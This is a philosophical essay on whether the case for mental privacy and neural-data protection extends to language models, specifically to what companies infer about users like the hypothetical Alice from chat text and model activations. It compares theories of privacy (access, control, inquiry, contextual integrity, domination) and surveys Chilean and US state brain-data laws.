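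The friend who reads your face is the hardest case for the mental-information definition, because she learns that you are upset before you have agreed to tell her. Defenders can answer that you have lost a little mental privacy but she has not violated your right to it. Whether a loss is also a violation depends partly on how she found out, whether you could have prevented it and what she does next. If she secretly filmed you and had software analyse your expressions for signs of depression, you would have good grounds to complain. This is the kind of difference Ryberg asks for, but it is a difference in how someone finds out, whether or not the evidence comes from the brain.

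Finally, suppose a hospital keeps a patient's functional MRI recording without her permission and never analyses it for mental states. Under the neural-data definition, keeping the recording is already a breach. Under the mental-information definition, nobody has yet gained access to her mind, and if Rose is right about the cerebroscope, perhaps nobody could. The patient still has a reason to object, because researchers may build better decoders while the recording is on file, and by then she may have no say in who uses them.

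## Does the case for mental privacy carry over to language models?

Alice's stored chats raise the same worry as a patient's stored brain scan, because better tools may later find more in them. The argument for giving her the same protection has three premises:

1. Mental privacy protects the contents of a person's mental life, whatever the source of the information.
2. Reading a latent user model yields such contents.
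3. The features that justified protecting neural data are also present in conversations with language models.

The conclusion is that these conversations, and whatever companies read from the activations, deserve the same protection as neural data. All three premises are partly true, and the exceptions affect how much protection the argument justifies.

### Does the source matter?

The first premise is the mental-information definition of mental privacy, which Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) come close to accepting in *Beyond neural data*. They point out that Colorado's legislature gave neural data extra protection because such data can reveal people's emotions and mental states. Eye-tracking data can reveal these too, but the new rules cover them only when a company uses them to identify someone.

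Magee and colleagues therefore want to protect *cognitive biometric data*. The term covers neural data and any other data from biometric devices and body sensors, such as heart-rate readings from a watch, that someone could process to infer mental states. The definition doesn't clearly cover a chat. The rhythm of Alice's typing might count as biometric, but her words probably wouldn't.

The omission is deliberate, since Magee and colleagues accept that sensors are not the only threat to mental privacy and list social media interactions among the sources of risk. They contrast their term with a wider one, *mental data*, which covers any data that someone could use to infer a mental state, and argue that a definition tied to sensors gives the law a clearer standard. That may be a good practical reason to stop at sensors. But they object that the reason for Colorado's rule also applies to cases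 the rule leaves out, and the same is true of their own definition.

In Horiuchi's matched case, two job applicants are marked as emotionally unstable and lose the job. Their scores are alike except that one comes from brain signals and the other from writing. A law that depends on the source of the score would protect only the applicant who wore a headset, which is hard to defend, and an employer could avoid the law by switching to text.

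However, the two applicants' situations are the same only on the employer's side. The applicant with the headset had little say over what it recorded, while the other chose what to write. The case is a good argument that *using* the two scores raises the same concerns, but it doesn't show that *obtaining* them does.

Horiuchi allows for this by adding features to the brain-signal version one at a time. The recording might be invasive, or the device might be closely integrated with the applicant's body or able to act on the applicant in response to its readings. Each feature can justify extra duties. On this view, the source of the information matters only when it brings such a feature with it.

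### Whose activations are they?

The second premise can still hold even if the activations belong to the machine. They are numbers in a company's computer, and reading them involves no contact with Alice's body, but who owns a record doesn't settle whose privacy is at stake. A hospital owns its files, and a stranger who reads one still invades the patient's privacy.

The objection is stronger if it is about what the activations represent. A probe finds at best the model's estimate of Alice, so using one is a little like reading in a colleague's diary that Alice seems anxious. The reader learns what the colleague thinks, but whether the reader also learns something about Alice depends on how perceptive the colleague is.

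A similar doubt applies to brain recordings. *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (2024) argues that brain data don't directly reveal mental content, although people can process them to predict it indirectly. If data that reveal mental content only indirectly posed no threat to mental privacy, most brain recordings would pose none.

Still, an important difference is that a language model receives only the user's text. Suppose Alice is anxious but writes a calm email, and a colleague who is calm types exactly the same words. The model receives the same input from both, so no probe or decoder could tell them apart. A brain recording might, because anxiety can affect Alice's brain signals without affecting her words.

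Reading a latent user model can therefore reveal Alice's mental life only as far as her words express it, though they can express more than she meant to say. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of mental health inferences from young people's private messages, distinguishes two risks. A language model may infer something the messages support but the writer didn't intend to reveal, or it may attribute a psychological state the messages don't support.

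An inference gives someone access to the contents of a person's mind only if it is correct, so the second premise is true of some inferences and false of others. Because of the error rates of such inferences, a company that receives a score usually can't tell whether it is correct. A rule that protected people only against correct inferences would therefore be very hard to apply.

Horiuchi avoids this problem by regulating mental-state attributions whether or not they are true. Alice could then challenge the label "anxious" without conceding that it fits her. Horiuchi also rejects the term "mental data" because it suggests that a score is a piece of somebody's mind. More accurate probes would make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't remove the need for such a rule, because they would also be more useful to someone who wants to monitor or manipulate people.

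The second premise also doesn't give activations any special status. Instead of using a probe, a company could give Alice's chat to another language model and ask whether she sounds anxious. If a law restricted only reading activations, companies could still get much the same score this way.

### Choosing words and choosing what they reveal

Someone who accepts all this could still object to the third premise, because Alice chose her words, whereas many brain signals are involuntary. In Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's example, a person who agrees to a recording by a meditation headset in the morning may also authorise the device to log small changes in anxiety or attention later in the day.

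Some brain implants can detect an intention before the user consciously acts on it, whereas a chatbot that receives only text can't respond to an intention that its user has never put into words. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman who played simple tunes by imagining pressing keys on a screen. Her implant detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to, and to her the piano seemed to play itself. Researchers at Synchron, an implant company, have decoded a signal that a user is about to select the wrong option, slightly before the user notices the mistake.

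But people can choose their words without knowing what others can infer from them. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 US adults could anticipate a language model's inferences. It used 32 short texts from an artificial dataset built for research on such inferences. Each text let a language model infer one of eight attributes of its fictional author: age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location or place of birth.

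Each participant read four texts and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An answer counted as correct if the participant chose one of the top two points for the attribute that could be inferred from the text. Participants were correct 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They did best on location, at 67 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. Only 8 per cent of participants identified the right attribute in all four texts, and 14 per cent identified it in none.

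Anyone who answered "likely" to everything would get full marks on this score. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, with half the credit for spotting the right attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58. The researchers compare this with 0.40 for random answers, but that baseline is low because random answers include the midpoint of the scale, which always counts as wrong. A participant who ignored the texts and answered "likely" every time, or "unlikely" every time, would score 0.50. Compared with 0.50, the participants' ability to anticipate inferences looks even weaker than the researchers suggest.

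Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. Only 28 per cent of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with half of the texts on the same task. In one text, the author wrote that doing an MBA had "felt right" and had opened doors "career-wise" and personally. One participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which hid the author's level of education. Another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA". Rewording was the most common strategy and the least effective, because it often kept the clue.

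Some of the inferences in the dataset are doubtful, such as the inference that someone who mentions finally learning to sort laundry is single. A participant who missed this may only have failed to foresee a stereotype. This makes little difference to the question of control, since people can't guard against a guess they don't expect, whether or not it is correct.

The study is less direct evidence about mental privacy than it might seem from its numbers. All eight attributes are demographic, and people may be better at noticing when their writing sounds nervous than when it reveals their income. Participants also judged other people's texts rather than their own. On the other hand, they knew they were looking for clues, whereas someone asking a chatbot for help with an email usually isn't looking for any.

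A chatbot can also influence which words people choose. In a covert personality assessment like the one Peters and colleagues tested, the user decides what to type, but the chatbot asks questions designed to draw out revealing answers.

The third premise therefore needs an exception. Like people who wear a headset, chatbot users often can't tell what others will infer from their data. But they can keep a thought to themselves by not typing it, whereas a brain implant may reveal thoughts that a person hasn't expressed. The part of the case for protecting neural data that rests on involuntary, unexpressed activity doesn't carry over to text.

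### Contextual integrity

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, accept something like the third premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They compare brain data with the data that companies collect by tracking people online, and find that both share the features said to make brain data special. They therefore argue that brain data raise urgent privacy problems but do not require a new right.

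They argue that other personal data share the features supposed to make brain data special, namely being revealing, hard to control and open to unforeseen analysis. Online advertisers also claim to detect people's hidden preferences, and according to leaked documents, Facebook could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed". Much of what people do online is habitual, and at present online tracking is harder to avoid than a brain scanner. Nobody knows what future analysts will extract from brain data, but the same is true of almost any personal data once a company combines them with other records.

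Susser and Cabrera think the demand for a new right rests on an outdated view of privacy as individual control over personal information. They prefer *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is respected when information flows fit the norms of the context they come from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition on which the information is shared. When a friend tells you a secret, for example, the transmission principle is that you keep it to yourself.

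Applying the theory to a new technology takes two steps. The first is to compare the new flow of information with the established one. Any difference is a provisional violation. The second is to ask whether the new flow threatens the purposes of the context. Susser and Cabrera give the example of a doctor's office that replaces its paper forms with an app. The app also sends patients' answers to a cloud storage company, which is a provisional violation. If patients then trust the doctor less and leave out symptoms, the app is undermining their care.

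Susser and Cabrera don't discuss language models, but their test would easily apply if the company that runs the chatbot sent Alice's employer an anxiety score based on her request for help with the sick-leave email.

| Part of the flow | Alice asks for help | Her employer gets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | The chatbot company | Her employer |
| Person it is about | Alice | Alice |
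| Type of information | Her request and the facts in it | An estimate of her state of mind |
| Transmission principle | The company uses it to draft the email | The employer may use it to judge her |

The new flow differs from the old one in everything except the person the information is about, so it provisionally counts as a violation. It also undermines the purpose of the old flow, since Alice can't safely get help with a difficult email if her employer learns how she felt while writing it. The same would be true if the score came from a headset. If a counselling service sent the same score to Alice's counsellor, with her knowledge, the flow might serve the service's purpose and be acceptable.

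One advantage of the theory is that it treats the two applicants in Horiuchi's case alike, regardless of whether a score is part of someone's mind. It also explains why the same score can be harmless in one setting and objectionable in another, which a rule based only on the type of information would not explain.

The test is less helpful when people disagree about what a context is for. Susser and Cabrera acknowledge that the theory can't definitively resolve such disagreements. They also note that brain data are too new to have established norms, so the first step has nothing to compare against and the test depends entirely on the second. Probe scores are also too new to have established norms, so the test has the same limitation there.

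Goering, Beck and colleagues respond in *Privacy Protections in and across Contexts* (2024) that privacy needs more than contextual integrity, and general-purpose chatbots suggest one reason why. Alice might ask the same chatbot about a spreadsheet, a rash and her marriage. These requests belong to contexts with different norms, but the company might describe them all as "using an assistant", with personalisation as part of the purpose. Whoever defines the context therefore largely decides whether privacy has been violated.

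### Does ordinary understanding become a violation?

A broad right to mental privacy may seem to forbid the everyday inferences people make about each other, which Susser and Cabrera call "natural mind reading" and regard as morally unproblematic and a key part of being a person. It might even forbid a chatbot to detect that Alice was confused and explain something again.

Horiuchi's category covers only attributions that technology produces or substantially shapes. It excludes people's unaided impressions of each other, ordinary next-word prediction, and personalisation based only on what users have chosen or done. It also excludes a spelling assistant, unless the assistant turns a user's history into something like a personality profile. Attributions within the category aren't automatically forbidden, because the duties Horiuchi describes vary with the risk.

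These limits deal with most of the worry, but exempting human impressions needs a justification. Suppose Alice's manager reads her email without using software to analyze it and writes "seems anxious" in her file. The note could harm Alice as much as a probe score would. If the source of information about her mind doesn't matter, it is unclear why it should matter whether a person or a program inferred it.

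The best answer is that the manager and the software make the inference in different ways. Alice knows her manager will read the email, so she can write it with the manager's reaction in mind, and she can form her own impression of the manager in return. A manager also has limited time, whereas software can score every message from every employee without their noticing. These are good reasons to regulate the software more strictly. But they concern secrecy, scale and unequal power, so anyone who relies on them accepts that mental privacy depends on more than what someone learns.

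### Three positions and their costs

One response to these problems is to protect only neural data, which doesn't require a new human right. Liv and Greenbaum (2024), in *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws*, agree with Susser and Cabrera that the existing right to privacy covers the mind, but argue that neural data need specific laws, as genetic data do. The scope of such laws is fairly clear, and they cover the involuntary signals that text can't supply.

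Anyone who takes this position must accept that the two applicants in Horiuchi's case get different protection for the same score, and that a crude headset reading may get more protection than a year of intimate chats. Even headset wearers may get less protection than they expect. Ienca and Farahany warn in the Scientific American article that laws about raw neural recordings can miss the inferences companies make by combining the recordings with other data.

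Protecting information by its content treats the two applicants alike, but it makes it harder to decide which information to protect. Somebody has to determine whether an "engagement" score is about a user's mind or only counts clicks. Defenders of this position must also either cover false attributions, which reveal nothing about a person's mind, or leave people unprotected against some of the most harmful scores. And if they want stricter rules for implants like Nancy Smith's, they have to base those rules on how the device obtains information, since the information may be no more intimate than the content of a chat.

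Relying on ordinary privacy rules avoids having to define mental information. Susser and Cabrera add that new rights could devalue existing ones and divide privacy campaigners. But they also say that privacy is under threat everywhere and that companies routinely move information from one context to another. Their position therefore offers Alice little unless the ordinary rules improve. They also limit their conclusion to the present, so better brain decoders could give them reason to revise it.

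In the matched case, protection by content and a well-enforced system of ordinary rules could reach the same verdict. They differ more over who bears the burden of proof. Under protection by content, the law treats inferences about the mind as sensitive from the start, so a company must justify an anxiety score before using it. Under contextual integrity, someone first has to notice the new flow of information and show that it harms the purposes of the context. Alice would struggle to do this, because she can't see the score and, if Wang and colleagues' results extend to mental states, she probably wouldn't guess that her email had revealed anything. This is a good reason to protect inferences about the mind by default, even though text doesn't need the extra safeguards appropriate for involuntary brain signals.

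## Whether a representation nobody reads can invade privacy

The case for protecting Alice has so far relied on somebody receiving a score about her, but most of what a language model computes about its users never reaches anyone. Suppose that while a chatbot drafts Alice's sick-leave email, its activations encode an estimate that she is anxious, and nobody ever looks at them. Philosophers who agree that reading her diary would invade her privacy disagree about whether this would too.

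### Forming, reading, storing and acting

The model *forms* the estimate when its activations start to encode it. Someone *reads* it by running a probe or decoder on the activations and looking at the output. The company *stores* it by keeping the activations or the output. The system *acts* on the estimate if it changes what Alice or anyone else receives, such as the wording of a draft or the choice of an advertisement.

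A nosy colleague who opens Alice's diary reads that she is anxious, believes it and remembers it almost at once, and may then treat her differently. With a language model, these steps can happen separately. A company can store scores about its users in a log that nobody opens, and a chatbot can act on an estimate that nobody has read or stored.

Three versions of Alice's case separate them. In the *discarded* version, the estimate doesn't affect the draft and the company deletes the activations at once. In the *readable* version, the company has a working anxiety probe and could run it on her conversation at any time, but hasn't. In the *adjusted* version, the chatbot writes a more apologetic draft because of the estimate, without telling her, and no employee ever knows.

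Activations are permanently lost less often than it might seem, because a company can regenerate them from a saved transcript. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is therefore closer to the case where someone could read the representation, at least if the company has a suitable probe or could train one.

### Access and control

Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, argues that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. She says she kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but he thinks he lost no privacy.

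Macnish draws the same conclusion about the phone and internet data that American and British intelligence agencies collected in bulk, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He thinks the agencies did not violate a person's privacy if nobody looked at that person's data, but that they may have done something worse.

The main rival view is that privacy is control over one's information, so losing that control is enough to lose privacy. Macnish considers the philosopher Julie Inness its most thorough defender. In one of her examples, a woman notices a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed. Inness thinks he has invaded her privacy even if he never sees her, because she had to hide in a place that should be under her control. Macnish replies that the man did violate her privacy by looking into a private room, but that making her hide was a separate wrong.

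In the readable version, the control view implies that Alice loses privacy as soon as the company can decide whether anyone learns of her anxiety, whereas Macnish's view implies that she loses none until somebody runs the probe.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, quoted in Munch's *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, raises a well-known objection to the control view. If a neighbour invents an X-ray device that sees through walls, you lose control over who can look at you, but he doesn't violate your right to privacy until he points it at your house. A company that has only trained a probe seems to be in a similar position, except that it already holds Alice's conversation, whereas the neighbour has collected nothing. The company is more like a neighbour who has photographed the inside of your house but not yet developed the film.

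Macnish thinks information can still cause harm when nobody has read it. In another version of his story, the diary's owner is a public figure. The stranger hasn't opened the diary, but she guesses from the owner's face that it contains a scandal, pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. The owner has lost no privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read the diary and kept quiet.

Macnish also uses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's classification of risks to examine who benefits and who is harmed. While you control your own information, you receive both the benefits and the harms of revealing it. Once someone else controls it, they can take the benefits and leave you with the harms. A company that could profit from anxiety scores has an incentive to do this. Alice can't check whether it has, so it is prudent for her to act as if it has, perhaps by no longer asking for help with difficult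 messages.

On both views, therefore, Alice has a complaint in the readable version, but the remedies differ. If her complaint is about the risk of access, the company can address it by making access very unlikely. Such safeguards are not enough if her complaint is about control, because the company still decides who has access.

### Can a program be the reader?

The adjusted version is harder for Macnish, because something did use the information. He assumes that access means access by a human, but leaves open whether an automated system counts. If it does, he writes, even his view implies a "gross violation of privacy" covering all the data the agencies' computers searched.

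People have argued about whether computer processing that no human sees can invade privacy since at least 2004, when Google launched Gmail, which scanned emails to choose advertisements. Grand Text Auto's *No Worries, It's Just Processing* (2004) quotes the defence that Google was not peeking: "It's computers doing processing." An article in The Register (2004) accepted that Gmail's design kept the intrusion small, but warned that treating computer analysis as something other than a search set a dangerous precedent, and predicted that police and intelligence agencies would extend it.

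The best argument for Google's position is that access requires understanding. Someone who looks at a diary in a language he can't read learns no secrets, and a program that matches words to advertisements understands even less. This was a reasonable argument about an advertising system in 2004. But a modern language model can combine clues from several messages and respond much as a perceptive reader would, so the diary comparison no longer fits well, whether or not the model understands anything. Still, exposure is unpleasant partly because another person now thinks of you differently, and in the adjusted version there is no such person.

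Chopra and White (2007) argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that privacy depends on what an artificial agent is able and empowered to do with data, whether or not a human has also seen it. This test avoids the question of whether the agent understands the data. Under it, the same estimate of Alice's anxiety matters little if the chatbot can only return a draft to her, and much more if it can also write to her employer's personnel system.

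Chopra and White also draw on the law of agency, under which knowledge that an agent gains can count as the knowledge of the person or company it acts for. If a shop assistant learns that a heater is faulty, the shop may not be able to claim that it didn't know. By analogy, a company could count as knowing that Alice is anxious even if none of its employees knows it. This would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by keeping humans out of the process. But it would be odd to attribute to a company every pattern that its model's activations encode, most of which nobody could list. Attribution is easier to defend for estimates that the system acts on.

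Machine reading can also lead to human reading. *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* compares data-mining with the work of the East German secret police, who steamed open letters and employed people to read them. It argues that being marked as a suspect by data-mining is not sufficient legal grounds for breaching someone's privacy. By the same reasoning, a high anxiety score would not by itself entitle an employee to open Alice's chat.

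### When drawing an inference is the wrong

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of emotional distress. Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets were scanned or ask their permission. It said the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". After a public outcry, Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

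In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use Radar to argue against another of Thomson's views, that people who let others see a picture, even by carelessly leaving it out, waive their right to privacy over it. The same reasoning seems to cover whatever others can infer from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, so people who don't realise what their words reveal, and would not have wanted to reveal it, keep their right over the inferred information.

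In their main example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, without realising that experts can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, although she published the DNA herself. They also imagine Annabel meeting Sherlock Holmes at a party. If he deduces the disorder by analysing her stories in his head, they think he infringes her right by making that effort, even if he never tells anyone.

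*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the opposite principle, that if a person has waived her right over some information, inferring more from it does not violate her privacy. This principle is simpler to apply, and it explains why people don't need permission to notice things. But it puts the whole burden of protecting privacy on the person who discloses the information, and people are bad at predicting what a language model can infer from their writing.

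Rumbold and Wilson limit their view by accepting that some inferences are unavoidable. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, you may know from one taste of his cooking whether he did, and you can't be blamed for knowing. A language model's training similarly leads it to form estimates of users such as Alice. But the company has a duty to respect their privacy, since it can choose whether to train a probe and whether to let an estimate change the replies. Forming the estimate is like tasting the dish, while running a probe for anxiety is closer to Sherlock Holmes deliberately deducing a stranger's secrets.

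They also exclude judgements of character. Whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide, so it isn't private information. "Anxious about asking for leave" describes a fact about Alice, but an employer might call "not resilient" a judgement and claim her right doesn't cover it. A company could exploit this by choosing labels that sound like judgements.

The duty applies only where there is reason to think the information was private and the person would want it kept private. Other considerations can also outweigh it. Rumbold and Wilson think you may be justified in telling your family that your sister has lost her job, if that lets them support her.

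Munch gives a different reason why an inference can wrong someone. He distinguishes privacy from the *right* to privacy. On his account, you have privacy about a fact with regard to another person as long as that person doesn't know it. The right to privacy, he argues, protects you against certain kinds of *inquiry*, which means trying to answer a question and taking steps towards the answer, such as gathering evidence. Someone who hides a camera in your house has begun an inquiry, so he can violate your right even if he never watches the footage and learns nothing.

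If someone secretly reads your diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about you, you have lost no privacy, because she knows nothing new. She has still violated your right to privacy. Similarly, a company that runs a probe on Alice and wrongly labels her anxious when she is calm may have violated her right by inquiring into her mind, even though it learned nothing about it.

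In the discarded version, the model is computing the next word and nobody has asked whether Alice is anxious, so there is no inquiry. In the readable version, whether there is an inquiry depends on what the company did. Munch says that buying an X-ray device in order to spy doesn't violate anyone's right until the buyer uses it, and training a probe on other people's conversations is similar. Saving Alice's activations in order to check her mood later is more like installing a camera. In the adjusted version, Munch's view that groups can inquire implies that a company that designed its chatbot to detect moods is inquiring into them, even if no individual employee is curious. If the chatbot learned to detect them in training because users gave higher ratings to replies that suited their mood, perhaps nobody is inquiring.

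Munch allows for accidental violations, such as when a man playing with an X-ray machine points it at what he thinks is a bare wall and sees into a neighbour's home. Munch would extend his account to people who carelessly take steps that could have been part of an inquiry. This seems right for the X-ray machine, but it makes the account much less useful for language models, because almost any computation about a user could be part of an inquiry. The extension needs a test of carelessness, such as whether the company had been warned that its model was adapting to users' moods.

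*Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects Munch's account in favour of a *risk view*, on which people have a right that others not put their privacy at substantial risk. The risk view suits the readable version, where the seriousness of Alice's complaint would depend on how likely someone is to run the probe. Munch objects that the incompetent diary reader violates a right even if she is very unlikely to learn anything.

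On all these views, the wrong is something a person or company does. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, instead treats privacy violations as states of belief or knowledge about others that are wrongful because they rest on illicit reasons, much as discrimination does. This view comes closest to making it wrong merely to form an estimate, for instance if a model represented Alice as anxious because she seemed to be a woman. But it would apply to the model only if its activations amounted to beliefs held for reasons. Otherwise, the complaint would have to be against a person who relied on the estimate.

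### Power that nobody uses

In republican political theory, people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. The theory calls this *domination*. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, argues that losing privacy can expose people to domination even if they never find out about the loss and nobody interferes with them afterwards. *Privacy in the republic* (2019) similarly treats privacy as protection against domination.

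This fits the readable version well. If the company can find out what worries Alice whenever it likes, and she can't prevent or detect this, she depends on its goodwill. The same idea also raises a doubt about the discarded version. A company that deletes everything today but could secretly stop doing so tomorrow still has power over her, so a promise to delete protects her only if somebody can enforce it.

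Roberts's argument is better at explaining why losing privacy is bad than at explaining when someone has lost it. It also isn't specific to activations, because a company that holds years of Alice's chats has much of this power from the text alone. A probe mainly makes the power easier to use on many people at once.

The table applies the main views to the three versions.

| View | Discarded | Readable | Adjusted |
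|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy as absence of access (Macnish) | No loss | No loss, but a risk of one | A loss only if use by a program counts as access |
| Privacy as control (Inness) | At most a brief loss | A loss | A loss |
| The agent's capacities (Chopra and White) | No breach if the system can do nothing with the estimate | Depends on what the system may do | Probably a breach if the system can use the estimate against her |
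| A right covering inferences (Rumbold and Wilson) | Probably no infringement, since the inference is hard to avoid | None until someone runs the probe | An infringement if the company could reasonably have prevented it |
| A right against inquiry (Munch) | No violation | A possible violation if the company saved her data to learn her mood | A possible violation if the company built the chatbot to detect moods |
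| Freedom from domination (Roberts) | A concern if the company can stop deleting at will | A concern | A concern |

None of these views gives Alice a strong complaint about the model merely forming the estimate. That seems right, because otherwise most helpful conversation would invade privacy.

In the adjusted version, privacy may not be the best name for the problem. It matters less that the chatbot has learned something about Alice than that she can't take its guess about her mood into account. She may send her manager an apology she would not have chosen, without knowing that the guess produced it, and if the guess is wrong, she won't know to correct it. A friend helping with the email might soften it for the same reason, but Alice could ask the friend why.

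### How people react to inferences about themselves

Rumbold and Wilson hold that whether an inference infringes someone's right depends partly on what that person would want kept private. Monteiro and colleagues collected some evidence on this by having 18 ChatGPT users rate how comfortable they were with inferences as well as how accurate the inferences were. The software had chosen about half of the inferences because it scored them as especially sensitive.

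On five-point scales, participants' average comfort with the 215 inferences was 3.97, and afterwards they rated themselves an average of 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, giving an average comfort rating of 1.74 to the 23 surprising ones and 3.17 to the 12 unsurprising ones. When one woman saw the inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to infer it from her earlier conversations.

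Participants also cared about who would use an inference and for what.

| Recipient and use | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Even the nine participants with the strongest general concerns about privacy rated the platform 3.56 on average. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with anyone else. They were less willing to share inferences about their relationships than about their interests, whoever the recipient was. But the survey paired each recipient with only one use, so it can't show whether people object to advertisers themselves or to being targeted.

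One participant did separate the two, and found visible advertisements less intrusive than a chatbot that changes how it talks to you: "I think that's when it gets creepy." Such a chatbot is close to the adjusted version of Alice's case. This is only one person's remark, but it gives a reason not to read the platform's 3.75 as approval of hidden adjustments. People may welcome better conversations and still object to a chatbot that treats them differently depending on their mood without telling them.

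The sample was small, American, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People who dread such inferences may also have been less likely to volunteer. Participants also saw each inference along with the messages it was based on. This may have reassured them in a way that a hidden estimate could not, since earlier research found that looking at a privacy dashboard reduced people's concern.

### What a reply gives away

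Acting on an estimate can also disclose it. The Register pointed out a simple case in 2004. Google said advertisers never saw the text of an email, but if a user clicked an advertisement that Gmail had matched to the text, the advertiser could infer something about what the email said.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with AI agents that carry out tasks and deal with other people on a user's behalf. These agents keep information about the user between tasks, often in a condensed form that omits the user's own words. Developers commonly consider this good for privacy because an attacker can't extract text that is no longer there.

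Li and colleagues took the position of an outsider the agent deals with in its normal work, such as a service provider. The outsider can see the agent's answers and actions, but not its records or the user's account. The researchers could infer some of what the agent had retained by comparing its choices across ordinary tasks. For example, repeated choices of vegetarian food when nobody has asked for it suggest that the user is vegetarian.

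Measured by how much information it recovered, the method scored more than six times as high as the best of seven existing attacks. That ratio doesn't show how much an outsider could learn in absolute terms, and existing attacks were at a disadvantage because they mostly look for stored text. More tellingly, the method also worked on three commercial-style memory services and a complete personal agent. Defences that filtered the agent's responses still let a substantial amount of information through. A stricter defence, which kept track of earlier requests, leaked less but also made the agent less useful to its owner. Some trade-off like this is hard to avoid, because personalisation is useful only if it changes what the agent does.

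The study concerns information that an agent retains about its user, so it isn't direct evidence about activations that last for a single reply, but the same reasoning applies to them. If an estimate changes a reply in a recognisable way, someone who sees the reply may be able to infer the estimate. In the adjusted version, Alice sends the apologetic draft to her manager. The manager might notice that it is more apologetic than the sick-leave requests other employees wrote with the same chatbot and conclude that she is anxious, even though nobody at the chatbot company looked at the model's estimate.

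## How the law treats neural data and inferred mental states

Suppose Alice buys a meditation headband that records her brain's electrical activity through her scalp, a method called *electroencephalography* (EEG). The headband's app gives her an anxiety score of 0.9. The next day she asks a chatbot for help with her sick-leave email, and the company behind it runs a probe on the model's activations, which also gives her an anxiety score of 0.9. The day after that, she uses the chatbot again, and the company saves the activations without analyzing them.

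Laws written for brain data generally cover the headband but not the chatbot. General privacy laws can cover both scores, but they often protect an inferred state of mind no more than a postal address. The law is least settled on the unread activations. Whether it covers them depends mostly on whether they count as *personal data*, the legal term for information about an identifiable person.

### Laws on brain data

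In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. According to Horiuchi, the amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and objected that it was keeping his brain recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them. It held that a company must get a customer's consent to the particular research before using their recordings for it, and can't infer that consent from the customer's agreement to other terms.

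In Chile, Alice could rely on this ruling to protect her headband data. Her emails also come from her brain activity in a loose sense, but a court that read the clause that broadly would have to protect everything people write. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover the probe score.

*States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, 2026) counts five US state laws on neural data in two years. All five define such data as information generated by measuring the nervous system, so none covers the probe score. The laws differ in how well they cover the headband. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

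| State | Nervous system covered | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Covers the data only if someone uses them, or intends to, for identification |
| California | Central and peripheral | Excludes information inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | Excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate |
| Connecticut | Central only | In force only since July 2026 |
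| Vermont | Central only | Takes effect in January 2028 |

Colorado's limit could exclude Alice's headband, because the app measures her mood and doesn't need to identify her from her brain signals. California's law applies, but gives her less control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* explains that Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, whereas California only lets consumers opt out of some uses.

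Vermont's law will be stricter. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company will need consent and will also have to show that the processing is reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected the data for. If Alice agreed to let the headband guide her meditation, the company couldn't simply reuse her recordings to sell advertising insights. A company might try to avoid this limit by listing advertising as one of its purposes from the start, and Cooley leaves open whether that would work.

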